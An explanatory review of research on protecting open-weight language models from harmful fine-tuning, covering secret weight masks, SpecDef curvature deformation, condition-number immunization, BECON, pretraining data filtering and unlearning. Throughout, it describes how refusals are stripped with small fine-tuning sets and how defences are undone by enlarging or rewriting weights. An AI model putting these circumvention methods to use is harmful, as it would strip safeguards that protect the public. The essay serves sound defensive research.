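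All of these tasks are harmless, but Wang, Li and colleagues count a lower score on them after fine-tuning as a success, partly because they want to stop other companies from profiting cheaply from a developer's investment. Blocking benign customers is one purpose of the method for such a developer, but a drawback for everyone else. The protection does not distinguish the insurer from the attacker.

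It may even hinder the insurer more. Wang, Li and colleagues didn't test harmful fine-tuning, and their models had no refusals to remove. Guo and colleagues removed most of Llama's refusals with 100 harmless examples, so an attacker who only wants compliance may need the model to learn very little. Losing a quarter or half of the usual progress might not stop them. An attacker who wants to teach the model hazardous knowledge needs it to learn more, and would probably lose about as much as a legitimate customer.

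### Small models and weak starting scores

The experiments used TinyLlama's design and GPT-2, a model from 2019. Each pre-training run used a single GPU and about 164 million tokens (20,000 updates, each on 32 blocks of 256 tokens). Developers commonly train current open-weight models on trillions of tokens.

This also weakens the claim that the mask leaves the released model's abilities intact. Before fine-tuning, the scores in the table are close to what a model would get by guessing or by always giving the same answer. Two models at that level will score about the same even if the mask has damaged one of them. GLUE also can't show whether a large model with 30% of its weights left untrained can still match its competitors at coding or mathematics, which a developer would need to know.

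Nobody appears to have independently tested Private Mask Pre-Training. Hong and colleagues' results for SOPHON are a reason not to rely on its original figures alone.

### Fine-tuning with the secret key

A developer can also give the mask to an approved customer, who then fine-tunes only the marked weights. On TinyLlama, this matched or beat fine-tuning without the mask on every GLUE task. But Wang, Li and colleagues say that it only partially makes up for the degradation. Their chart compares customers with and without the mask but leaves out the unprotected model. Retained customization for an approved customer is therefore above the values in the table by an unknown amount.

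Other researchers lock the whole model with a key. In AdaLoc, from *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), the key is a small set of important weights that the developer withholds. Without them, accuracy on a 100-class image test falls to 1.02%, about the level of guessing. Approved customers fine-tune only the key, and this matches or exceeds full fine-tuning on image classifiers and BERT-type language models. *LoREnc* (2026) similarly gives key holders normal outputs and everyone else badly degraded ones.

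AdaLoc seems to work better for approved customers than the private mask, but it prevents the public from using the model. The private mask lets anyone run the model and restricts only effective fine-tuning to key holders. A developer could sell the keys, though their value would depend on what unprotected open models offer.

The mask works as a key that separates users the developer has approved from those it hasn't, but an approved customer can use it for harmful training as easily as for insurance letters. Safety would therefore depend on how well the developer vets customers and whether they keep the mask secret. At one bit per weight, TinyLlama's mask would take up about 138 megabytes, which is easy to copy. Customers might also have to keep their fine-tuned models private, because a published one could reveal the mask.

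Wang, Li and colleagues consider an attacker who tries to infer the mask from gradients. They argue that this won't work if the attacker has a limited number of observations and doesn't know what share of the weights the mask covers, because the gradients of marked and unmarked weights overlap too much. But someone who has downloaded the model can make as many observations as they like, and the paper gives the default share. The researchers don't discuss what happens if a customer leaks the mask. Anyone who obtained it could fine-tune as effectively as an approved customer, for any purpose. The developer couldn't replace the mask without pre-training a new model, and the old weights would still be in circulation.

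## Slowing fine-tuning by changing the curvature of the loss

Private Mask Pre-Training leaves steep directions in a model as a by-product of freezing some of its weights. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues create steepness deliberately with SpecDef (Spectral Deformation), which takes seconds to apply and hardly changes the model's outputs but obstructs every kind of fine-tuning. Other researchers have tried to raise the curvature only for harmful data.

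### Why a steep error forces small steps

Take a model with a single weight $w$ and an error of $\tfrac12 h w^2$, which is lowest at $w = 0$. Here $h$ is the curvature and the gradient is $hw$, so one training step gives

$$w_{t+1} = (1 - \eta h)\,w_t$$

For example, a weight might start at $w = 1$ with a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.1. If the curvature $h$ is 2, the weight moves to 0.8, then 0.64, and on towards zero. If $h$ is 200, it jumps to −19 and then to 361. The weight gets closer to zero only when $\eta$ is below $2/h$, which is 1 when $h$ is 2 and 0.01 when $h$ is 200.

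Training slows when one weight has much lower curvature than another. High curvature alone doesn't slow it, because a single weight with curvature $h$ reaches the bottom in one step if the learning rate is $1/h$. If two weights have curvatures of 200 and 2, the ideal learning rate for the first is 0.005. At that rate, each step removes only 1% of the second weight's remaining distance from its best value, so getting within 1% of that value takes about 460 steps. The ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, here 100, is called the condition number, written $\kappa$.

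### How many steps are enough

For a model with billions of weights, the smoothness constant $L$ takes the place of $h$. It caps how quickly the gradient can change as the weights move, and it is at least as large as the largest curvature. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues use two standard results that depend on it. Plain gradient descent on an error with smoothness $L$ brings the gradient's length down to $\epsilon$ within

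$$k \ge \frac{\big(L\,\lVert\theta_0 - \theta_*\rVert\big)^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

steps, where $\theta_0$ stands for the released weights and $\theta_*$ for weights at which the gradient is zero. If the error is also convex, meaning shaped like a single bowl, a faster method devised by the mathematician Yurii Nesterov comes within $\epsilon$ of the lowest error after

$$k \ge \sqrt{\frac{2L\,\lVert\theta_0 - \theta_*\rVert^2}{\epsilon}} - 1$$

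steps. Making $L$ 100 times larger multiplies the bound for plain gradient descent by 10,000 and Nesterov's by about 10. The distance between the weights matters in both formulas too, but a pre-trained model already lies close to good weights for most tasks, and attempts to increase that distance haven't worked.

These bounds give a number of steps that is always enough, though an attacker may need fewer. No method that uses only gradients can beat Nesterov's rate on every convex loss, but a particular model may be far easier to fine-tune than the worst case. Nguyen and colleagues raise the same objection to defences based on the condition number.

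SpecDef therefore depends mostly on the limit on step size. Many language models learn nothing at learning rates below about $10^{-6}$, because the updates are too small to have any effect. If the curvature is high enough, the largest stable learning rate is below that threshold, so any rate high enough for the model to learn also makes training unstable and wrecks the model.

### How SpecDef raises the curvature

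Because the full table of curvatures is too large to compute, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues work from the weight matrices instead. A matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and those amounts are its singular values. They prove that for any suitable weight matrix $W$ inside the network, the largest curvature is at least

$$\sigma_A\;\sigma_{\max}(W)\;\sigma_C\,\cos\theta_1\cos\theta_2$$

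where $\sigma_{\max}(W)$ is the matrix's largest singular value, $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_C$ are singular values of the calculations around it, and the angles measure how well the directions of these parts line up. Raising $\sigma_{\max}(W)$ therefore raises the curvature, unless the parts meet at nearly a right angle, in which case the cosines are close to zero and the bound guarantees almost nothing. SpecDef reduces that risk by raising several singular values in several layers.

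Stretching one matrix would normally change the model's answers, so SpecDef adds a second matrix that shrinks the same directions by the same factor. For example, a tiny model that multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$ halves the input when $a = 0.5$ and $b = 1$, and also when $a = 500$ and $b = 0.001$. For a squared error and an input of 1, the largest curvature around the best weights is $a^2 + b^2$, which is 1.25 for the first pair and about 250,000 for the second. The largest stable learning rate therefore drops from 1.6 to 0.000008, although the two models give identical answers.

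In most of their experiments, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues picked five layers at random and multiplied the 25 largest singular values in each by a factor $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ was 1,000, 100,000 or a billion, scores on MMLU and on three tests of commonsense and science reasoning changed by at most one point, and some rose. TAR lowered MMLU scores far more and needed much more computation. SpecDef takes less than 15 seconds to process ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI with about 20 billion parameters.

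### What happened to fine-tuning

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues compared SpecDef with ten earlier defences, all of which failed at some learning rate. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B in two ways. In one, they retrained a version that had unlearned hazardous biology, until it scored above 60% on the WMDP biology questions. In the other, they trained the model on harmful examples from BeaverTails until its harmfulness score passed 60%. They stopped a run early if it diverged, meaning that its perplexity (the exponential of the average error) doubled. They also trained GPT-OSS-20B with low-rank adapters.

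The table shows the average final score and the average number of steps at the lowest and highest learning rates they tried.

| Model and training | Learning rate | Unprotected | $\alpha$ = 1,000 | $\alpha$ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, hazardous biology | $10^{-6}$ | 61.6% after 120 steps | 42.4% after 176 | 20.4% after 13 |
| Llama, hazardous biology | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 65.1% after 33 | 21.8% after 10 | 19.0% after 10 |
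| Llama, harmful examples | $10^{-6}$ | 61.9% after 293 | 67.4% after 33 | 61.7% after 13 |
| Llama, harmful examples | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 74.7% after 40 | 24.9% after 10 | 15.9% after 10 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, adapters | $10^{-4}$ | 61% after 580 | 67% after 16 | 26% after 10 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, adapters | $10^{-3}$ | 62% after 193 | 26% after 10 | 0% after 10 |

At a multiplier of 10,000, every run on hazardous biology diverged at all five learning rates, and accuracy stayed close to the model's initial 20.4%. Every adapter run on GPT-OSS-20B diverged too. Training algorithms that estimate or adapt to curvature didn't get round the defence. The best of them, Muon, failed in every run once the multiplier reached 100,000.

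Refusals were harder to protect. At the lowest learning rate, some runs on harmful examples still succeeded with a multiplier of 10,000, and in far fewer steps than on the unprotected model. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues expected weak settings to speed up training, because a multiplier too small to cause divergence still enlarges the gradients. A developer who sets the multiplier too low could therefore make the model easier to attack. All the runs on harmful examples diverged at every learning rate only when the multiplier was a million, with harmfulness below 5%.

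### Customers lose the ability to fine-tune

These experiments test only attacks, so they don't measure how much legitimate customization survives. But Rosati, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that SpecDef "prevents training on all distributions". The mathematics also implies this, because the curvature comes from the weight matrices, which are the same whether the next batch of training data is harmful or legitimate.

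At a multiplier that works, retained customization should therefore be zero or lower. If the insurer's unprotected model goes from 50% to 90% accuracy while the protected one diverges and ends at 20%, the ratio is −30/40, or −0.75. The insurer could go back to the original weights, but would gain nothing from fine-tuning. The adapter runs on GPT-OSS-20B show that training fewer weights does not avoid this problem. In Stable Diffusion, an image generator, SpecDef prevented 50 passes of adapter training from restoring Van Gogh's style, which the developers had erased. An artist who wants to teach the model her own style would use the same kind of training.

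Customers who only write prompts can still use the model as supplied, which loses almost no quality under SpecDef. The method does add matrices that the computer has to store and run. When Rosati, Zeng and colleagues protected every layer of a model with 360 million parameters, it grew to 876 million.

They recommend SpecDef for the accidental setting, which they call the safety regime. SpecDef would prevent the accidents that Guo and colleagues caused with 100 harmless examples, but it does so by preventing the fine-tuning, so a well-meaning customer also loses the benefits of fine-tuning.

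### The cost of undoing it

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues prove a limit on their own method, and others like it, in the adversarial setting. The result covers any change that leaves a model's outputs the same but can raise its curvature as high as the developer likes. Such a change has to act through the weight matrices if the model is a feed-forward network (layers of weight matrices with simple functions between them), its inputs are limited in size, and the functions between layers don't greatly amplify differences or bend sharply. They extend the result to the attention and normalization parts of modern language models under further technical conditions.

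They then show how much it costs to reverse. Let $M$ be the largest singular value in the protected model. An attacker who knows about the defence and accepts a model $k$ times as large can bring that value down to

$$M^{1/k}$$

without changing the outputs. If $M$ is a million, a model twice the size has a largest value of 1,000, and one six times the size has a largest value of 10. The developer can make $M$ larger almost for free, but the attacker's cost grows only with its logarithm. Going from a million to a trillion merely doubles the growth needed to reach 10.

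Rosati, Zeng and colleagues conclude that this attack works against any open-weight defence that tries to slow harmful training. That goes somewhat beyond the two theorems, since it also relies on their argument that the alternatives to curvature, such as trapping the attacker in a poor local optimum, are impractical. They cite earlier theory and failed attempts to support this argument but don't prove it themselves. The limit looks solid for defences that work through curvature.

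Without SpecDef, ten steps of harmful fine-tuning were enough to remove the refusals of SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, the small model that grew to 876 million parameters. With SpecDef on all layers, removing them required a model about 4 times larger at a multiplier of 100,000, 6 times at a million and 10 times at ten million, relative to its size after SpecDef. These multiples are rough. The final model in the last case had 4.99 billion parameters, which is 5.7 times 876 million and nearly 14 times the original 360 million. It used 9.3 gigabytes of graphics memory instead of 1.6, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

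An attacker could do that on one good gaming computer. If the 14-fold growth carried over to an 8-billion-parameter model with every layer protected, the attacker would have to train about 110 billion parameters. That would stop most individuals but not a well-funded group. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues also expect high training costs to deter only attackers with little skill or money.

Honest customers can restore fine-tuning with the same effort as attackers, and they have a reason to do so. Once one of them publishes a restored version, attackers can use it without that effort. Rosati and others warned about this pressure in 2024.

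### Raising the curvature for one task only

The condition number depends on the data as well as the weights, so a developer might be able to raise it for harmful data and leave it alone for everything else. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, worked out when this is possible in a simple case. The user keeps the released model frozen and trains only a linear classifier on its outputs, a technique called linear probing. The released part is a single matrix $\theta$, and the error is squared. Gradient descent then approaches the best classifier $w_*$ at a rate that satisfies

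$$\lVert w_t - w_*\rVert^2 \le \Big(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\Big)^t\,\lVert w_0 - w_*\rVert^2$$

so the number of steps that is always enough grows roughly in proportion to $\kappa$. The table of curvatures has a simple form:

$$H = \theta^\top K\,\theta$$

Here $K$ measures how strongly the inputs in the user's data vary in each direction. Harmless and harmful users have different $K$ but the same $\theta$.

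Suppose the harmless data has strength 4 along one axis and 1 along another, and the harmful data has 1 and 4. Both condition numbers start at 4. If $\theta$ doubles everything along the second axis, the strengths along that axis quadruple. The harmless task then has curvatures of 4 and 4, so its condition number falls to 1 and it becomes easier to learn. The harmful task has curvatures of 1 and 16, so its condition number rises to 16. But if the harmful data had the same strengths as the harmless data along both axes, its condition number would also have fallen to 1.

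According to Zheng and colleagues, no $\theta$ can make both the harmful task as hard as possible and the harmless one as easy as possible when the main directions of the two datasets line up perfectly, in the same order of strength. This matches Hong and colleagues' finding that SOPHON did much more damage to a permitted task that closely resembled the forbidden one. Insurance letters and weapons chemistry may well vary in different directions, but a vaccine laboratory's data probably shares many directions with a bioweapon maker's. Selectivity would matter most for customers like the laboratory.

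Zheng and colleagues' algorithm adds one penalty that lowers the condition number of the harmless task and another that raises it for the harmful one. They prove that a small enough step on the first penalty always lowers the harmless condition number, provided the largest singular value of that task's curvature table is unique. A small enough step on the second always raises the harmful condition number, provided the smallest singular value of the harmful task's table is unique. These guarantees hold for each step taken separately, but the algorithm takes both at once, along with ordinary training, and they acknowledge that the guarantees may not hold for the combined step.

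The benign guarantee is also narrow. It covers only the task the model was pre-trained on, because the theory includes only one harmless task. It doesn't ensure that a customer's new task will be easy to learn, and it doesn't apply when $\theta$ itself changes, as in full fine-tuning and low-rank adaptation.

The method worked well on simple data. In a house-price dataset, the condition number of the task to be obstructed, predicting sale prices, rose 19-fold, while that of the permitted task fell to about a twentieth of its starting value. The method also succeeded on all 90 pairs of tasks built from handwritten digits, whereas an earlier immunization method succeeded on one. Zheng and colleagues then tried it on two image networks trained on ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, although the theory doesn't cover networks of this kind. They used harmless tasks as stand-ins for the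 harmful one.

| Network | Task to obstruct | Condition number, obstructed task | Condition number, ImageNet | ImageNet accuracy before | ImageNet accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Recognizing car models | × 2.4 | × 0.70 | 68.2% | 62.4% |
| ResNet18 | Recognizing the country in a photo | × 3.3 | × 0.40 | 68.2% | 65.0% |
| ViT | Recognizing car models | × 7.9 | × 0.32 | 81.8% | 82.8% |
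| ViT | Recognizing the country in a photo | × 20.9 | × 0.70 | 81.8% | 83.2% |

ResNet18 lost 3 to 6 points of accuracy on ImageNet, while ViT, a newer design, gained slightly. Both networks had already been trained on ImageNet, so these figures show how well they kept their existing abilities, not how well a customer could fine-tune them on a new task. The protection also slows fine-tuning only modestly, since a condition number 2.4 times higher means perhaps 2.4 times as many steps, which an attacker would hardly notice.

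### Flat ground as well as steep

A high condition number can also fail to slow an attacker at all. In the example with curvatures of 200 and 2, the steep weight reached its best value in one step. If that weight is the one that matters for harmful behaviour, the attacker needs only that one step, even though $\kappa = 100$.

Nguyen and colleagues address this by proving a lower bound on the error that remains after $t+1$ steps. When the condition number is very large compared with the length of the run, their bound simplifies to approximately

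$$L(\theta_{t+1}) - L_* \;\gtrsim\; \big(L(\theta_0) - L_*\big) - \eta\sum_i \lVert\nabla L(\theta_i)\rVert^2$$

where $L$ is now the attacker's error and $L_*$ its lowest possible value. The attacker's total progress can't exceed the learning rate times the sum of the squared gradient lengths. At a learning rate of 0.01, a gradient of length 2 allows a reduction of at most 0.04 per step, and a gradient of length 0.2 allows 0.0004. A defence should therefore put the released weights on a plateau, where harmful data produces only tiny gradients. It also needs high curvature, because a large learning rate would otherwise carry the attacker across the plateau.

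The method, BECON, trains for both. It takes one short trial step along the harmful gradient and penalizes the model by the amount that step reduces the harmful error. To raise the condition number without computing the curvature table, it splits a batch of harmful examples into groups and compares their gradients. The length of the longest gradient gives a lower bound on the largest curvature, and the length of the shortest gives an upper bound on the smallest, so BECON trains the model to make these lengths differ more. The two aims partly conflict, because the first favors short gradients and the second requires at least one long one.

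Nguyen and colleagues report that BECON largely keeps both general utility and the ability to learn benign tasks, in language models tested for fine-tuning services, open-weight release and unlearning. Their theorems don't guarantee this experimental result. The bounds here describe training on the harmful error and put no limit on how much BECON slows a benign task. They also assume that the error curves upwards in every direction, which isn't true of large language models, and they depend on the gradients throughout the attack. BECON's trial step checks the slope only close to the released weights, and the slope may be steeper once an attacker gets past the plateau.

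### Guarantees for one kind of data

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues suggested making SpecDef more selective by combining it with the approach of Zheng and colleagues, tying particular singular values to particular data. *Distribution-specific curvature control with finite-sample guarantees for open-weight safety* (Rosati, Dadsetan and others, 2026) takes up that aim. Its guarantees are "finite-sample" in that they are based on a limited number of examples, which is all a developer ever has of harmful data. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) groups it with SpecDef as work that changes curvature while preserving a model's outputs, with convergence guarantees that hold under specified assumptions about the attack.

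A proof that training on harmful data is slow doesn't guarantee a customer that training on insurance letters or toxicology reports will be fast. That would take a separate bound for the benign data, and the limit found by Zheng and colleagues suggests this bound would get weaker as the two kinds of data became more alike. The assumptions about the attack matter too, because output-preserving changes to a model can speed up fine-tuning as well as slow it down. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues use this fact to show that removing information from a model doesn't certify slow recovery.

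The linear limit would still apply to a selective defence, if Rosati, Zeng and colleagues are right that it applies to every defence that slows harmful training. A motivated attacker could still get past the defence by paying for a larger model. A selective defence also wouldn't do much to prevent accidents, because harmless data can weaken refusals too, and the defence wouldn't slow training on it. It would be most useful to an honest customer whose file contains a few harmful examples by mistake, since those examples would have little effect while the model learned what the customer wanted from the rest.

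## Filtering hazardous material out of pretraining

Raising a model's curvature obstructs the training step, which every customer needs. A developer can leave that step alone and limit what the model knows instead, by removing text on a hazardous subject from the data before the model first trains on it. Fine-tuning then has nothing to restore, but the weights stay fully trainable, so an insurer who teaches the model to sort letters should get the whole benefit. (Developers of biological models, which train on genetic or protein sequences, can leave out hazardous sequences in the same way.)

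### How the filter works

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues filtered weapons-related biology out of the pretraining data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. They built a list of 6,178 technical terms by having a language model extract them from about 15,000 scientific papers that experts had labelled as close to hazardous work. A simple program flags every document that contains at least two of these terms. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, can then clear the flagged documents that are harmless.

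The strong version of the filter skips the classifier and drops every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the main dataset, or about 35 million documents. The weak version does the same for most of the training but uses the classifier in the final phase. All the models trained on 550 billion tokens, and the 50 billion in the final phase came from text richer in science. In that phase, the weak version removed 5.0% of the documents, compared with 9.4% for the strong version. Building the two-stage filter and running it on all the data takes 0.83% as much computation as training one model.

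The filter removes a lot of harmless text. In a test that included ordinary web pages, the list of terms caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. More than a third of the test set was hazardous, and hazardous text is rarer in real training data, so the share of false alarms there is probably much higher. Even the weak filter removed a news report on oil prices during the pandemic, a page about a cancelled basketball tournament and a programmer's question about protecting compiled code. O'Brien and colleagues chose to filter too much rather than too little, and they expect better classifiers to remove less harmless text.

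Filtering individual tokens is more precise than dropping whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject and tried to preserve ability in biology, the most closely related subject. Their method leaves medical tokens out of the training error, and one version also hides them from the model. For the same drop in medical ability, it reduced ability in biology less than document filtering did.

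After token-level filtering, the largest model tested, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. After document filtering, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation. Both kinds of filtering were more effective on larger models.

### Ability before any fine-tuning

The table gives the accuracy of O'Brien and colleagues' models in percent. The hazardous-knowledge columns use WMDP biology questions. The multiple-choice column excludes 405 questions that three other models could answer from the answer options alone. In the next column, the model doesn't see the four options together, and the option it gives the highest probability counts as its answer. The last column averages MMLU with three tests of common sense and reading.

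| Model | Hazardous knowledge, multiple choice | Hazardous knowledge, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

The strong filter reduced the model to guessing when the answer options were hidden, but the model still scored about 10 points above guessing when they were visible. General ability hardly changed, and the weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from a 7-point gain on one reading test.

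These models are weak, however. O'Brien and colleagues trained them only until the unfiltered one passed 50% on the full set of WMDP biology questions, where it scored 52.8%, compared with 72.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their experiments can't show whether removing 8% of the documents would hurt performance more in a competitive model.

### Ten thousand steps of adversarial training

To test tamper resistance, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on papers close to the hazardous subject for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, using both full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters. They report that the filtered models resisted this better than models with safeguards added after training, by more than a factor of ten.

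They also say that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms. Each run took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. The 305 million tokens are about 0.06% of the number used in pretraining.

They expect attackers to be limited mainly by a lack of good data. Creating the WMDP questions and datasets cost over $200,000, and actually dangerous material should be harder to assemble. This argument is strongest for knowledge that is scarce or scattered, but the papers in their own test came from PubMed, a public database of biomedical literature.

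### What happens under ordinary fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues also ran the same fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles from the WikiText dataset, as an example of harmless adaptation. The filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change, so an honest customer is unlikely to undo the filter by accident. Circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal response to harmful text, quickly stopped working under this training.

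The WikiText test shows that the safeguard survives customization, but it doesn't measure how much the customer gains. O'Brien and colleagues came closer to measuring that when they fine-tuned the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, to check that the filtered model's low scores didn't come from unfamiliarity with the format. Only the reading test score improved much, from 51.9% to 61.6% for the unfiltered model and from 54.1% to 61.7% for the filtered one, which gives retained customization of 7.6/9.7, or 0.79. The ratio is below 1 only because the filtered model started higher, since both models ended with about the same score. MMLU accuracy fell by 2 to 3 points in both models, so this fine-tuning didn't closely resemble what a customer would do.

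The best evidence comes from Rathi and Radford, who trained filtered and unfiltered versions of their largest models to hold conversations, using the same data for both. The two versions then responded to non-medical requests from Alpaca about equally well. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned the models to answer multiple-choice questions, and the filtered versions scored around chance on medical exams with no noticeable loss in biology, other sciences or the humanities. Neither experiment taught a specialized skill such as sorting insurance letters, but there is no obvious reason filtering would interfere with one. People whose work needs the filtered subject have to start fine-tuning from a model that is worse at it.

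### Text in the prompt, and refusals

A model can use information it never learned if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 hard questions about biological threats, each answerable from the summary of a scientific paper. Their filtered models did well when the summary was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking stopped the filtered models from using the summary this way, but no model they tested resisted attacks that combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

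O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the filtered-out text could read it without the model, which limits how much the model helps. Legitimate users can also benefit from a filtered model's ability to use the missing material when it is supplied. A provider that keeps the weights could filter the pretraining data and give trusted customers a database of what was removed, and a laboratory with a filtered open-weight model could put its own documents in the prompt.

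Filtering also does little to protect refusals. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another group, one of which was trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning, and it was easier to manipulate with examples in the prompt. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as a willingness to comply. If so, an insurer's fine-tuning would weaken a filtered model's refusals as it does any other model's, though the filtered model could reveal less about the filtered subject.

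In Rathi and Radford's experiments, models trained with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered models did. This result goes against some researchers' earlier worry that a model needs to know a subject to refuse questions about it.

### The October 2026 challenge

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues dispute that the filtered models' slow relearning comes from missing knowledge. They fine-tuned the strongly filtered and unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* models on WMDP's biology questions for 293 steps of four questions each, and kept 100 other questions for testing. They also rewrote each model's weights without changing its outputs or using any training or data. (SpecDef uses a rewriting with the same property to slow training.) One rewriting sped up learning in the filtered model, and another slowed it in the unfiltered model. The table gives the mean and standard deviation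 of accuracy over three runs, and the median number of steps to reach 60% on the training questions.

| Model | Training questions | Held-out questions | Steps to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9 ± 1.8% | 60.0 ± 2.2% | 125 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5 ± 5.0% | 45.3 ± 4.1% | 150 |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3 ± 4.4% | 54.0 ± 5.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5 ± 7.6% | 42.7 ± 5.4% | 225 |

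After its weights were rewritten, the filtered model learned the training questions as well as the unfiltered one. The unfiltered model, once slowed, took longer to reach 60% than the original filtered model. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues conclude that filtering "may have little to no tamper-resistance effect" once an attacker can rewrite the weights.

### Why missing information doesn't guarantee slow relearning

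The theory behind the experiment uses mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. If a developer removes every hazardous document and nothing else in the training depends on those documents, the mutual information between the weights and the documents is zero. One might hope to derive from this a guaranteed minimum number of steps for relearning the material.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues prove that a guarantee based on mutual information alone can't work in general. Rewriting a model's weights without changing its outputs leaves the mutual information the same but can change how fast the model learns. The guarantee would have to give the same minimum number of training steps for every rewritten version, so that minimum could be no higher than the number the fastest-learning version needs.

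Their simplest example has one weight $a$. The input $x$ is either 1 or −1, the correct answer is $x$ itself, and the model predicts $ax$. The developer releases it with $a = 0$, so it predicts 0 whatever the input and reveals nothing about the answer. The error is

$$\tfrac12(a-1)^2$$

and its gradient at $a = 0$ is −1. With a learning rate of 1, a single step moves $a$ from 0 to 1, where every prediction is correct. The model had no knowledge of the task, but its input was already in a form that made the task trivial to learn.

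Real models may have a similar advantage, because the remaining text teaches them to read scientific prose and follow an argument, and covers much of the neighbouring science. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues saw this in a tiny version of BERT that they trained to sort news stories and then made to forget two of the four topics. The model needed 252 steps on average to relearn those topics. A pretrained copy that had never been taught the task needed 75, while a model with random weights hadn't learned them after 1,000. The copy was much worse at the other two topics, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that general pretraining can matter more than previous training on the task.

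### What the challenge leaves open

The theorem concerns guarantees, and Rosati, Carbo and colleagues say in their discussion that it does not limit the usefulness of filtering. Filtering could still slow most attacks in practice. Their experiment on the *Deep Ignorance* models is the evidence against that, but it is too small to settle the question.

The held-out questions test knowledge better than the training questions, since a model can memorize the answers to questions it has trained on. Rewriting closed 8.7 points of a 14.7-point gap on the held-out questions. The remaining 6 points amount to six of the 100 questions, and an accuracy near 55% on that many questions has a sampling error of about 5 points, so the remaining gap could be real or noise. The standard deviations in the table don't include this error, because the three runs used the same test and differed only in the order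 of the training questions.

The comparison is also uneven, because the researchers looked for faster learning only in the filtered model. If a similar rewriting speeds up the unfiltered model too, that model would regain its lead. By their own argument, a fair test would compare the fastest version of each model.

WMDP is also an awkward test for such a short run. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on its biology questions, and that nearly a third of them can be answered from the options alone. A model that trains on 1,172 of these questions may learn how they are written as well as the biology. *Deep Ignorance* instead tested whether a model could learn the subject from hundreds of millions of tokens of scientific papers, and nobody has yet repeated that longer attack on a rewritten model. The mathematics also covers only plain gradient descent,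 so other training algorithms would need their own analysis.

O'Brien and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply. Until someone runs the longer test, the *Deep Ignorance* result is good evidence that filtering slows an ordinary attacker, and weaker evidence that it slows one who knows how to prepare the weights.

### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning takes less compute than filtering because the developer doesn't have to pretrain a new model. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless data tends to bring back the forgotten material, even when the data contains none of it. Ideally, this wouldn't happen in a model retrained without that material. Some unlearning methods may also avoid it. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that knowledge removed from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with its method, JensUn++, did not return after fine-tuning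 on harmless data. This result is encouraging for accidental relearning, but it is little evidence that the method would withstand a deliberate attack.

Rewriting an unlearned model can also make it relearn faster. When Rosati, Carbo and colleagues rewrote the BERT model that had forgotten two topics, relearning time in one run fell from 280 steps to 25.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) compared filtering and unlearning, again with medicine as the subject to remove. It also tested a third approach, called suppression during pretraining. This approach filters the data first. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, it takes one step that raises the model's error on some of the removed medical documents. The table shows the results for models with about 1 billion parameters. The middle columns give the increase in error on exam-style questions compared with an unfiltered model, so a low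 number means the ability survived. The last column shows how much PubMed text each model needed before it predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model did.

| Protection | Medicine | Biology | General subjects | PubMed tokens to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 | 0.10 million |
| Filtering tokens | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning (RMU) | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 | 0.15 million |
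| Filtering documents, with suppression | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 | 2.09 million |

Unlearning initially reduced medical ability the most, but fine-tuning restored it almost as quickly as it did after filtering alone. With suppression, recovery took about 20 times as much fine-tuning, and biology ability fell less than with unlearning or token filtering. The multiple was 3 in the smallest model (113 million parameters) and grew with model size.

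In the first row, a model trained on almost no medical text caught up after 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning, about the length of a novel, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood 305 million. The tests differ, since a model can predict medical text better by picking up its vocabulary and style, while the WMDP questions require particular facts. Glarou and Jaggi also filtered a much broader subject out of a much smaller model. Even so, a developer can't assume that the resistance *Deep Ignorance* reports from filtering alone will carry over to another subject.

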